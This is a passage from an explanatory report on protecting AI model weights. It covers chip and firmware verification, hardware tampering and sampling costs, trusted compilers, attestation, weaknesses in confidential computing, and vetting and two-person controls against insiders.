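Training across several sites is harder to reconcile with isolation. Each Weight Enclave must stay in one building, and sites that train a model together normally exchange far more data than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that staff could carry encrypted disks between the sites once a day, but acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. They leave open whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers in series. A company that depends on distributed training would have to change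 how it trains or accept a weaker boundary.

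## Chips, firmware and the match between checked design and running machine

A separation kernel can keep an image decoder away from the weights only if the processor enforces the limits the kernel sets. Software proofs also depend on the hardware, because the model *M* describes how the processor is supposed to behave. The owner therefore needs evidence that the hardware works as described and that the machine in the rack is the one people checked.

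### From circuit description to silicon

Engineers write a chip's design in a hardware description language such as Verilog, specifying how each storage cell gets its next value at each clock tick. Software tools turn this description into a network of logic gates and then into a layout of transistors and wires, which a factory makes in silicon.

Design teams do much of their checking by simulation, running a description of the chip on test inputs before anyone makes it. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so a simulator can try only a tiny fraction of them. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to rare divisions because a table on the chip lacked some entries. Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips.

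A proof covers every possible input. To show that two versions of a circuit do the same thing, a tool uses a solver to search for an input that makes their outputs differ. If none exists, the versions are equivalent. A whole processor is harder to verify because it starts new instructions before earlier ones have finished. Engineers have to prove that, from every state the processor can reach, each instruction changes the registers and memory exactly as the specification requires. As with program loops, they need invariants to rule out the states it can't reach.

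*Verifying x86 Instruction Implementations* (Goel, Slobodova and colleagues, 2019) describes how Centaur, a maker of x86 processors, verified individual instructions from decoding to the smaller steps that carry them out. The paper notes that nobody had yet completely verified an industrial design. Gao (2021) verified a research processor with CHERI's protected pointers and found several previously unknown bugs. According to lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025), researchers at Oxford and Cambridge built a framework for proving that another CHERI processor matches the official RISC-V specification over any number of clock cycles. That processor is a small one for embedded devices, whereas a data-centre processor works on hundreds of instructions at once, often out of order.

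A processor's specification can also be too weak, so CHERI's developers proved that the instruction set itself has certain security properties, as the Cambridge blog Light Blue Touchpaper explains.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one specialist used AI agents to produce application code, a verified compiler and a small RISC-V processor in five weeks. He submitted the chip for manufacture. Lean checked the step from the specification to generated circuit code. Solvers checked the later steps down to the network of gates, because no public tool could translate general Verilog into Lean. The separate checkers disagreed twice, and the agents had to reconcile them.

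The proof covered only part of the chip. In the version Hickey submitted in August 2026, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from Lean-checked definitions, and agents wrote the circuit code for the other 614 directly. The proof also did not cover whether real transistors behave like ideal gates.

### AI agents and an accelerator design

In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) survey AI tools for every stage of checking a chip's security, from listing what needs protection to designing repairs. They warn that AI-generated tests and properties are useful only if they run correctly and constrain the design.

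AI agents also examined one module of NVDLA, an accelerator whose design Nvidia has published. The module receives commands that configure the accelerator's parts, including those that read and write memory directly. Each command has 50 bits, of which 16 give an address, 32 hold data and two describe the type of request. None of these bits identifies the sender, so the module can't check whether the sender has permission. The agents wrote 31 test commands, and in simulation the module forwarded 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator. The remaining one had an unused address.

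All 30 results are evidence of a single missing check. Circuits around the module may already block unauthorised senders, and Hasan and colleagues don't claim that any product is exploitable. But the agents found that the module relies on those circuits to do so, which a designer who reuses it needs to know. An outside team could find this because the design is public. The designs of the accelerators that train leading models are trade secrets, so buyers have to rely on the manufacturer's own checks or negotiate access.

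### When the chip and its description differ

A proof about machine code can fail to hold even on a flawless chip if the model describes the chip incorrectly. The xv6 proof exposed an error in the official RISC-V model, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found one in the model's translation into Lean. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) modeled 3,155 x86 instruction variants and tested the model on more than 7,000 cases. In the process they found errors in the x86 reference manual, which other models and many programmers rely on.

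The model must also describe the processor that the software will run on. The x86 theorem that Leip presents holds only for the processor in the team's development machine, because on a different one glibc could select versions of its functions that the proof doesn't cover.

Testers can look for places where a finished chip departs from a correct description. Google's *The Reptar CPU Vulnerability* describes a flaw in Intel processors that put them into states that should have been impossible. An unprivileged program could use the flaw to halt the processor, even from inside a virtual machine, so one cloud customer could have stopped a server that others were using.

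*Fuzzilicon* (2025) adapts greybox fuzzing to finished x86 chips. It records which parts of the processor's microcode, the internal program that carries out complex instructions, each test reaches. According to a machine-written review from Conference Intel, it produced five new findings about Intel processors.

A design flaw is present in every copy of a chip, but a manufacturing defect may affect only one core, and wear can cause a defect after years of use. Operators therefore have to test each core repeatedly during its life, whereas a software team can fix a bug for all users at once.

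### Flaws that no update can remove

A manufacturer can change some of a finished processor's behaviour by issuing new microcode, as Intel did for Reptar, but microcode can't change the chip's physical circuits. TechSpot's *Intel confirms Hyper-Threading flaw affecting three CPU generations* (2026) reports that Intel won't correct the silicon of three generations of its Core processors, in which abnormal delays to a thread can cause unexpected behaviour. *Intel lists Hyper-Threading bug as 'No Fix'* (Downing, 2026) adds that a firmware update may reduce the problem. Intel has not disclosed which instructions cause the delays or how long they last, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the flaw matters for security.

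The first instructions a chip runs are usually in read-only memory, which the factory fills once, so attackers can't alter them and the manufacturer can't correct them. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot memory of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch console. The boot code copied data from a USB connection without properly checking its length, so an attacker who connected to the device by USB could run unsigned software. Nvidia could correct new chips but not the millions already sold.

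The program in boot memory is an excellent candidate for machine-checked proof because it is small and never changes, and a missed flaw lasts as long as the chip.

The firmware that runs next is larger but replaceable. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) describes a vulnerability in open-source code that many hardware makers build into their firmware. The flaw is in the part that lets a server load its operating system over a network. In lab tests, Google's researchers used it to bypass Secure Boot, which should stop a computer from starting unsigned software.

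Google's AI system found this flaw in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September. Developers corrected the shared code on 15 October, but each server maker then had to prepare updates for its own machines. HPE's first listed updates date from mid-November, and MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that the remaining fixes may take months. Since two AI systems found the same flaw within about four months of each other, an attacker with a similar model could plausibly have found it too.

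### What a correct processor may leak

Suppose the gatekeeper checks that *i* is less than 100 before looking up entry *i* in a table of 100 entries. If someone asks for an entry far beyond the end of the table, the gatekeeper correctly refuses. But in a Spectre attack, the processor predicts that the check will pass and reads whatever is stored where that entry would be before the check finishes.

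When the processor detects its mistake, it discards the results, so the registers and memory match the specification. The cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, may still hold data that the processor loaded because of the secret value. Later reads of that data are faster, so an attacker who can time them may be able to infer the secret. An instruction-level proof of the gatekeeper does not rule out this leak because its model leaves out the cache and timing.

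Engineers could add every cache, queue and predictor to the model, but manufacturers keep many of these details secret, and each new chip would need a new proof. Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed a simpler arrangement in 2021, a contract that states what a processor may leak. It resembles the two-run definition of confidentiality. Let *C*(*p*, *s*) be everything the contract allows to leak when program *p* starts in state *s*, such as the addresses it reads and the branches it takes. Let *H*(*p*, *s*) be everything an attacker can measure on the chip. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program *p* and every pair of starting states *s* and *s*′,

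*C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *s*′) implies *H*(*p*, *s*) = *H*(*p*, *s*′).

The chip's designers prove this once. A programmer, without knowing how the chip works inside, then proves that *C* is the same whatever the secret is. Together, the two proofs show that an attacker can't learn the secret from any measurement in *H*.

A contract might permit leaks only from instructions that the program really executes. This is convenient for programmers, but a processor that leaks through wrong guesses violates it. A weaker contract also permits leaks from wrongly guessed paths. More processors satisfy it, but programmers must then keep secrets out of those paths too, which can make their programs slower.

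Researchers have proved that some small open-source RISC-V processors satisfy such contracts. They have to test commercial processors instead, because the designs are secret. Microsoft's Revizor tool generates random programs and pairs of inputs for which the contract permits the same leaks, then checks whether the chip reveals any difference between them. It has found contract violations in Intel and AMD processors. *Fuzzilicon* can also detect variants of Spectre automatically, according to Conference Intel.

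Even a proved contract covers only the measurements included in *H*. In 2022, researchers showed that some processors run slightly slower when the data they handle makes them use more power, so a secret can affect timing even if the program always executes the same instructions. A participant on the seL4 mailing list raises the broader problem of hardware state that is undocumented or missing from the formal model. An owner can avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the weights on dedicated machines, where strangers can't run programs or take precise measurements.

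### Changes made by a designer or a factory

A malicious designer can add a circuit that does nothing until it receives a secret value, then gives a program full control. If the value has 64 bits, random testing is extremely unlikely to find it. But a proof that the processor follows its specification will fail if the circuit can ever make the processor deviate from its instruction set, however rare the trigger is. Such a proof can't rule out a circuit that follows the specification and leaks data by radio or power use.

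The proof also doesn't cover changes made after the designers hand over the design. A factory could add a few gates, or alter existing ones without moving any wires. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors could weaken a chip's random number generator so much that an attacker could guess its keys. The chip still passed its built-in tests, and ordinary optical inspection would not have revealed the change.

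To look for such changes, a laboratory removes the chip's layers one by one and photographs them with an electron microscope. Software compares the images with the intended layout. In a 2023 experiment by Endres Puschner and colleagues, this method found 37 of 40 deliberate differences in four chips, with about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells. The chips came from manufacturing processes of 28 to 90 nanometres, but current AI accelerators have much smaller features and many billions of transistors. X-ray methods can resolve features of a few nanometres, but only in tiny samples cut from a chip.

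*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned layout with its original hardware description among the main unsolved problems in checking AI chips. A laboratory that has the factory's layout file can compare the images with that file instead, but the result is only as reliable as the evidence that the file matches the verified design.

Because imaging destroys the chip, an owner can inspect only a sample. Suppose one chip in 1,000 is altered and the inspection always detects it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips all look clean is 0.999ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

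*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by 0.001 is 3,000. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, the destroyed chips alone would cost about $90 million. If each inspection detected an altered chip only 90% of the time, the owner would need to inspect 3,328 chips.

The number depends heavily on how many chips the attacker changes. For a delivery of 100,000, it is:

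| Altered chips in the delivery | Chips to inspect for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Imaging a sample of chips is a good way to catch a factory that alters every chip, provided the imaging can reveal the change. It is nearly useless against an attacker who intercepts one parcel and replaces the accelerator inside. The owner can make such a swap harder by choosing the sample after delivery, keeping suppliers from knowing which machine will get which chip, and checking every chip's weight, power use and X-ray image. These nondestructive checks can find a crude replacement but may miss a few added gates.

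Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring suspect accelerators with separate devices, which could record the data passing between chips or the power the chips use, then compare the records with the work the operator declared. They designed this for treaties between states, but it would also suit an owner who distrusts a supplier. They acknowledge that many of the necessary devices have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Leaking a 32-byte secret would also barely affect either measurement.

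### From source code to machine code

Even on sound hardware, the running program may differ from the source code that people audited. In 1984, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how a compiler could cause this. His altered compiler added a secret password to the Unix login program when compiling it. It also recognised the compiler's own source code and added both tricks to every new compiler it produced. An auditor could read the source of both programs, find nothing wrong and recompile everything, and the login program would still accept the secret password.

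David A. Wheeler developed an answer that uses a second compiler. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code and *T* the second compiler.

1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *A*₁, should behave like *A*, although its machine code differs because *T* produced it.
2. Compile *s* with *A*₁ to get *A*₂.
3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is an honest compiler that its makers built from *s* by using *A* itself, then *A* and *A*₁ turn *s* into the same machine code, so *A*₂ and *A* are identical. If *A* contains Thompson's tricks, *A*₂ and *A* differ unless *T* contains a matching set. *T* can be old, slow and written by strangers, as long as the attacker did not corrupt it in the same way, and the owner can repeat the test with several compilers. A match shows that *A* corresponds to its source, so any remaining flaws are visible in the source.

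A compiler that nobody has tampered with can still introduce bugs. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* (2026) describes how an engineer spent more than $10,000 in one afternoon on AI agents that searched for bugs in LLVM, which Rust's compiler and AMD's accelerator compiler are built on. The agents found hundreds of plausible bugs, many of which could turn a correct program into faulty machine code. The machine-code proofs described earlier avoid both problems because they apply to the compiler's output.

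For everything else, the owner needs a way to check that the machine code matches its source. Compiling the same program twice often gives different files, because the compiler includes the date or handles files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the same source and tools gets the same file, bit for bit. If five organisations in different countries each build the gatekeeper and get identical files, an attacker would have to corrupt all five, or a tool they share, to add something.

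Builders should also start from the reviewed repository and compare any release package with it. In 2024, an attacker who had become a maintainer of the compression library XZ hid a backdoor in its release packages, with a crucial part missing from the public code repository. Every organisation that built the library from those packages would have reproduced the backdoor.

### Finding out what a machine is running

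A server can check its software as it starts. With Secure Boot, each program verifies the signature on the next and refuses to run it if the signature is wrong. With measured boot, each program instead records the next one's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the program changes. The hashes go into a register in a security chip, which starts at zero and accepts only one kind of update:

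new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program).

Nobody can set the register directly. Suppose the firmware loads a kernel, which loads the gatekeeper. If an attacker replaces the kernel, the firmware records a different hash, and no later program can bring the register to its expected value.

Attestation lets a remote verifier check the register's value. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the value, using a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. If the build is reproducible, the verifier can compile the audited source, calculate what the register should contain, and compare that with the signed value.

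A dishonest operator could still give one customer a special version of the software with a valid signature. A public log makes this harder. The operator must publish the hash of every version in an append-only list, and customers refuse to connect to a machine whose software is not on it. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, its AI service for phones and computers. The hashes form a tree, so a customer needs only about 20 of them to check that a list of a million entries includes a given version. The operator can't give a customer a bad version without leaving a record that everyone can inspect, though the log doesn't make that version safe.

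Measurements identify the program that started but don't show what happens to it afterwards. An inference server with the vLLM overflow would have had the expected hash both before and after an attacker took it over. The EDK II flaw is more serious because the firmware helps to take the measurements, and an attacker who controls it early enough may be able to report false hashes for everything that follows. Attestation is still useful in that case because the owner can use it to list the servers whose firmware predates the repair and withhold keys from them.

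### Confidential computing

The operator of a server can normally read all its memory. Confidential computing takes this ability away from the operator, the operating system and the hypervisor. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program or virtual machine with a key that never leaves the chip, and blocks other software from reading it. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines.

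Nvidia's data-centre accelerators extend the protection to AI models. The protected virtual machine and the accelerator check each other's attestations, agree on a key, and then encrypt everything that passes between them. The accelerator decrypts the data and computes on it in memory that the host can't read. The owner of the weights can keep them encrypted on disk and configure a key server to release the decryption key only to machines with the right attestation.

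Intel's TDX moves trust from the operator's software to Intel's own, because it relies on a firmware module to manage the protected virtual machines. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026) applied formal methods to this module. These methods let engineers verify one procedure at a time, for all starting values that satisfy stated conditions. A tester would need a long series of calls to put the module in each of those starting states.

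The encryption has a weakness that an attacker with physical access to the memory modules can exploit. To save time and space, current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An attacker who can read the traffic between the processor and its memory can therefore see when a value repeats, and one who can alter that traffic may be able to restore an old value. Designers knew this but assumed that reading such a fast connection would require expensive laboratory equipment.

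In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that undermined the assumption. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Less than $50 | Brief access to a server with DDR4 memory, and control of its software | Reads and changes data protected by SGX, and defeats SEV-SNP's attestation |
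| WireTap | Less than $1,000 | Access to a server with DDR4 memory, and control of its software | Extracts an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | Access to a server with DDR5 memory, and control of its software | Extracts attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines, reads secrets protected by SEV-SNP, and undermines attestation for Nvidia accelerators |

TEE.fail matters most for new data centres because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. A stolen attestation key is worse than one stolen secret because the thief can use it to sign a statement that any machine is a genuine, protected one running the approved software. A key server that accepts the statement will send that machine the key to the weights, even if the program receiving it is the thief's own.

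Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD announced no plans for a fix. Nvidia pointed to physical security and the processor's protections as ways to reduce the risk. The vendors' position matches their documentation, but many customers adopted confidential computing because they did not want to trust the company that houses the servers. That company has all the access these attacks require. An attacker of SL5 strength can also bribe a technician or intercept a server on its way to the data centre.

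In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, an attack that, unlike the interposer attacks, needs no added circuit board. It lets a malicious host take control of programs inside virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP. AMD released microcode updates for it. Processor makers would have to add fresh randomness and integrity checks to memory encryption to repair the weakness behind the interposer attacks, which would reduce speed, use more memory and require new chips.

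Until then, an owner can still make a stolen key much less useful. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief can buy one, extract its attestation key in a private laboratory and impersonate a protected machine. If it accepts only processors the owner registered on delivery, the thief has to attack one of those, which would take somebody who can enter the building and work on a registered server without raising suspicion. Sealed enclosures that erase their keys when opened would make the attack harder still. Specialists surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth in importance.

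## Justifying trust in the people and AI agents who have access

Even if the gatekeeper program is fully proven to meet its specification and runs on a perfect chip, an approved employee who wants to sell the weights can ask for them, and the program will send them as specified. An owner's confidence in a system therefore can't exceed their confidence in its users, or in the limits on what those users can do. If there is a 1% chance that someone who can copy the weights without help will steal them, no proof about the software can bring the chance of theft below 1%.

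A user is a person, organisation or AI agent with legitimate access. An insider is a user who turns that access against the owner. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a US jury convicted one insider of stealing AI secrets. Trial evidence showed that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. None of the alleged steps required exploiting a vulnerability.

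### Identity, conduct and limits

People who say they trust a user may mean that they know who the user is, that they have reason to expect the user to behave well, or that any misbehavior would be harmless or quickly detected. Each claim needs different evidence.

Passwords and ID checks are evidence of who someone is, though that evidence can be wrong. Gekker and colleagues mention North Korean operatives who got American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. Background checks and years of good work are evidence of how someone behaves. OpenAI knew who its engineer was, so a better identity check would not have helped.

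Access limits apply to everyone, whatever their motives, because employees can't leak files they can't open. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew this lesson from the case and want tighter controls on what employees can access. According to AsiaOne's sources, anyone who could access OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls, and that its main code collection does not contain the model weights.

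### Vetting when spies are rare

No known test can guarantee that a person is trustworthy, mainly because spies are rare. An official US definition, which RAND quotes in a guide for applicants, nevertheless describes personnel vetting as the process the government uses "to make sure" that the people who work for it can be trusted.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the problem with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies. Everyone takes a polygraph test, which measures heart rate and other bodily reactions to questions. The examiners can set the test to catch most spies or to clear most loyal staff. The last two rows of the table follow from the Council's figures.

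| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal staff who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 1 in 201 | 1 in 21 |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

An owner deciding whom to trust needs the last row. Let *b* be the share of spies in the workforce, *s* the share of spies who fail the test, and *f* the share of loyal staff who fail it. Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who passes is a spy:

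*b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

With *b* = 0.001, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.16, passing the test lowers the probability that someone is a spy from 0.001 to about 0.00024, only about a fourfold reduction.

If the errors of repeated polygraph tests were independent, five passes in a row would bring the chance that someone is a spy below one in a million, but 58% of loyal staff would fail at least one of the five. A spy who has learned to beat one polygraph will probably beat the next, so the errors are unlikely to be independent. Combining different kinds of checks should work better in theory, but the National Research Council found no serious studies of this.

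The Council also considered its example too favourable to the polygraph. The example assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. In all 57 studies behind the Council's accuracy estimates, examiners asked about specific incidents, typically mock crimes, while screening relies on vaguer questions about a person's whole past. The Council thought polygraphs might still deter spies and prompt confessions because people believe in them, but the same belief could lead an agency to relax its other precautions. Six years later, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expanding and abolishing the department's polygraph screening among the options for Congress.

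Nobody knows the value of *b* at an AI company. An SL5 attacker can focus its recruiting on whichever company has the most valuable model, so figures from other workplaces may be far too low for *b*.

The number of people with access matters as much as the quality of the test. Suppose 100 employees can each copy the weights. If one in 1,000 staff is a spy, the chance that the group includes at least one spy is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. If all 100 have passed the polygraph at its more sensitive setting, the chance is 2.4%. With only ten people and no test, it is 1%.

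Gekker and colleagues explain that ordinary commercial background checks cover criminal records and past employment, while a US government clearance also examines finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use. The broader check can reveal people vulnerable to bribery or blackmail. Its error rate is hard to measure because a spy who passes looks just like a loyal employee.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) suggests that AI companies could use thorough vetting, strong deterrence and a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety. It adds that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk from foreign agents. The low number of flags is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence. In the polygraph example, the setting that flagged only 41 people missed eight of the ten spies.

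### Watching for changes after hiring

An employee may pass every check honestly and become an insider threat later. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites a former FBI counterintelligence operative who says recruiters rarely begin by asking for secrets. They may make first contact at a conference, through a business introduction or on a dating app. By the time a security officer raises concerns, the target may trust the recruiter more than the officer.

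Companies therefore monitor what employees do with their access, but monitoring may detect a theft only after it has happened. Google's systems detected suspicious activity by an engineer, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. According to L'Orient Today's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran*, US prosecutors allege that a device linked to her opened sensitive documents in Iran that December. If so, Google's monitoring detected her activity but did not stop the documents from leaving the company.

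Because spies are rare, monitoring has the same problem as vetting. If a monitor wrongly flags each employee once in 1,000 working days, a company with 10,000 employees has ten false alarms every working day, and someone has to investigate each one. A former head of the US agency that screens people for clearances told Navy Times that automated tools are extremely useful for finding patterns of concern, but that human analysts must assess context and intent (*After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties*, 2026).

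A company can use employees' behavior as evidence as well as security logs. According to the US guidance on which Thiergart and colleagues build the SL5 draft, conflicts with coworkers and signs of resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime. To use such signs, a company's personnel, legal and security departments need to share information, which raises privacy concerns.

### When two people must approve

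A company can avoid relying on any single employee by requiring two people to approve each dangerous action. If a share *q* of the staff is corrupt, and each approver's corruption is independent of the other's, the chance that both are corrupt is *q*². If *q* is one in 1,000, that chance is one in a million, far lower than any vetting could achieve.

The company can enforce the rule with cryptography. Let *k* be the key that decrypts the weights. One custodian holds a random number *r* of the same length, and the other holds *k* ⊕ *r*, where ⊕ gives 1 in each position where the two numbers' bits differ and 0 where they match. Together the custodians can recover *k*, because (*k* ⊕ *r*) ⊕ *r* = *k*. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key.

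The calculation assumes that the people with access act independently, which may not hold if the same party recruits several of them. Burnson (2019), *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged in Saudi Government Spy Plot*, reports that two former Twitter employees were charged with helping the Saudi government spy on its critics. A jury convicted one of them in 2022, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. Family ties can also make people less independent. SpaceDaily's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran* (2026) reports that the three engineers whom US prosecutors accuse of sending secrets to Iran are two sisters and the husband of one of them.

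Two approvers can also both fail even if neither is corrupt. If they use the same kind of laptop, an attacker may be able to take over both with one exploit and give both approvals. An honest approver who sees fifty routine requests a day may also stop reading them. The table shows the effect of each weakness when one employee in 1,000 is corrupt. The rates in the left-hand column are assumptions.

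| What links the two approvals | Chance that a bad request gets both |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One corrupt employee in ten has recruited the other approver | 1 in 10,000 |
| Honest approvers wave through half of all bad requests | 1 in 2,000 |
| There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an attacker can take over both laptops with one exploit | 1 in 1,000 |

The system must also prevent corrupt employees from choosing each other as approvers. Among 100 possible approvers, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 1 in 215, and two who can pair up can approve anything. If the system picks the second approver at random from the other 99, a corrupt pair has only a 1 in 99 chance of succeeding on each attempt, and every failed attempt shows the request to someone who is probably honest.

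The owner can partly repair the other weaknesses. Approvers can use separate, simple devices that display exactly what they are approving. The company can measure careless approval by sending planted bad requests. If approvers reject all 300 of them, the rule of three limits the share they would let through to 1%, provided they can't recognise the planted ones. Adding approvers also helps, but less than it would if they were independent. If each extra approver has a one-in-ten chance of belonging to the same conspiracy, the company needs four approvers instead of two to reduce the chance that all of them are conspirators to one in a million.

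### What the SL5 draft asks of staff

Thiergart and colleagues sort every job at an AI company into five sensitivity levels by its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances.

| Level | Extra checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
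| 3 | More monitoring | Report foreign contacts, accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Report travel, accept the two-person rule |
| 5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

At least one level 5 custodian must help approve any operation on the weights. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. The guidance underlying the draft recommends rotating approval duties so that the same pair doesn't always work together.

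The company rescreens people every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. At level 5, if an attacker recruited a custodian at a random moment, the next screening would be six and a half months away on average. Gekker and colleagues point out that one insider could steal years of research in minutes, so limiting what a custodian can do alone matters much more than how often the company screens people.

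The SL5 draft describes its scheme as the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances, but leaves open whether a private scheme can be enough. Gekker and colleagues propose that governments help, either with full clearances or tailored checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services. They also want companies to give each employee only the information their job requires. The experts they consulted ranked government-style checks tenth for cost-effectiveness.

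Former officials similarly told Congress that intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum had already listed help with vetting among the support agencies may offer.

### Objections to stricter rules

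Counterintelligence salaries are a minor cost for large AI companies. Ma reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, OpenAI hired 22 and Nvidia hired 16, and that most salaries in the AI industry are between $200,000 and $500,000. At those salaries, all 71 people together would earn roughly $14 million to $36 million a year.

Delay is a bigger drawback of strict security. A former OpenAI researcher quoted by AsiaOne wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one of AsiaOne's sources says the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure in August. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can slow research, put off talented applicants and make a company depend on a few cleared people.

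Privacy law can also make it harder to vet candidates. Just Security explains that a California employer who commissions an outside investigation of a candidate must disclose its nature and scope, get written permission and let the candidate request the report. A specialist in economic espionage told the US Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a spy could learn what the investigators know. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. That would solve the company's problem, but employees couldn't correct errors in files they can't see. If such checks lead to nearly as many false accusations as polygraphs do, most of the people they harm will be loyal.

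The sharpest dispute is about nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the rule on 30 June. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the US in 2023 were born or educated abroad, so Just Security argues that a general ban would push talent towards competitors. It prefers to examine a person's conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing financial ties there, with closer scrutiny for more sensitive access.

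The signatories of a letter about Chinese nationals at US national laboratories, described in The Washington Times (2026), take the opposing view. They argue that vetting can't identify everyone with ties to the Communist Party, and that the Chinese government can compel even scientists without such ties to hand over what they learn. Compulsion is a weakness of vetting by conduct, because a government may be able to threaten the relatives of a person with a spotless record.

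Nationality is still a very poor test for spies. Suppose that 3,000 of a company's 10,000 employees come from one country and that all ten of its spies are among them. Banning people from that country would remove the ten spies and 2,990 loyal people, a worse rate of false accusation than the polygraph's. It also wouldn't stop the attacker from recruiting the next spy from the remaining 7,000. Stricter limits on each person's actions protect against compulsion as well as bribery, and they apply equally to every nationality.

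### Customers whom the company never meets

An AI company can't vet millions of customers the way it vets its staff, so its security claim should cover every request that anyone could send. For example, the vLLM attack worked before the server had checked the sender's key.

Identity checks are more useful against misuse of the model itself, such as using it to find vulnerabilities in other people's systems. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme follows the principle that access to advanced hacking abilities should grow with trust, validation and safeguards, as set out in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April, OpenAI added further tiers for people who provide more evidence that they work in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying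 New Models*.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants must show government ID. Since 1 September, members have also needed a passkey, a secret key stored in a physical device. The device signs a fresh challenge at each login and never reveals the key, so a fake login page can't capture it. Members without a passkey return to standard access. OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries, according to SecurityBrief US.

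A passkey is excellent evidence that a registered device took part in the login. It is weaker evidence that the verified researcher was holding the device, and no evidence of what the researcher intends. When the customer is a company, OpenAI's terms make the company's answers and assurances part of the contract. False answers would give OpenAI grounds to act later, but an intelligence service could set up a real security company whose employees all have genuine identity documents. The checks mostly make it slower and more expensive for a banned user to return under another name.

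### AI agents as users

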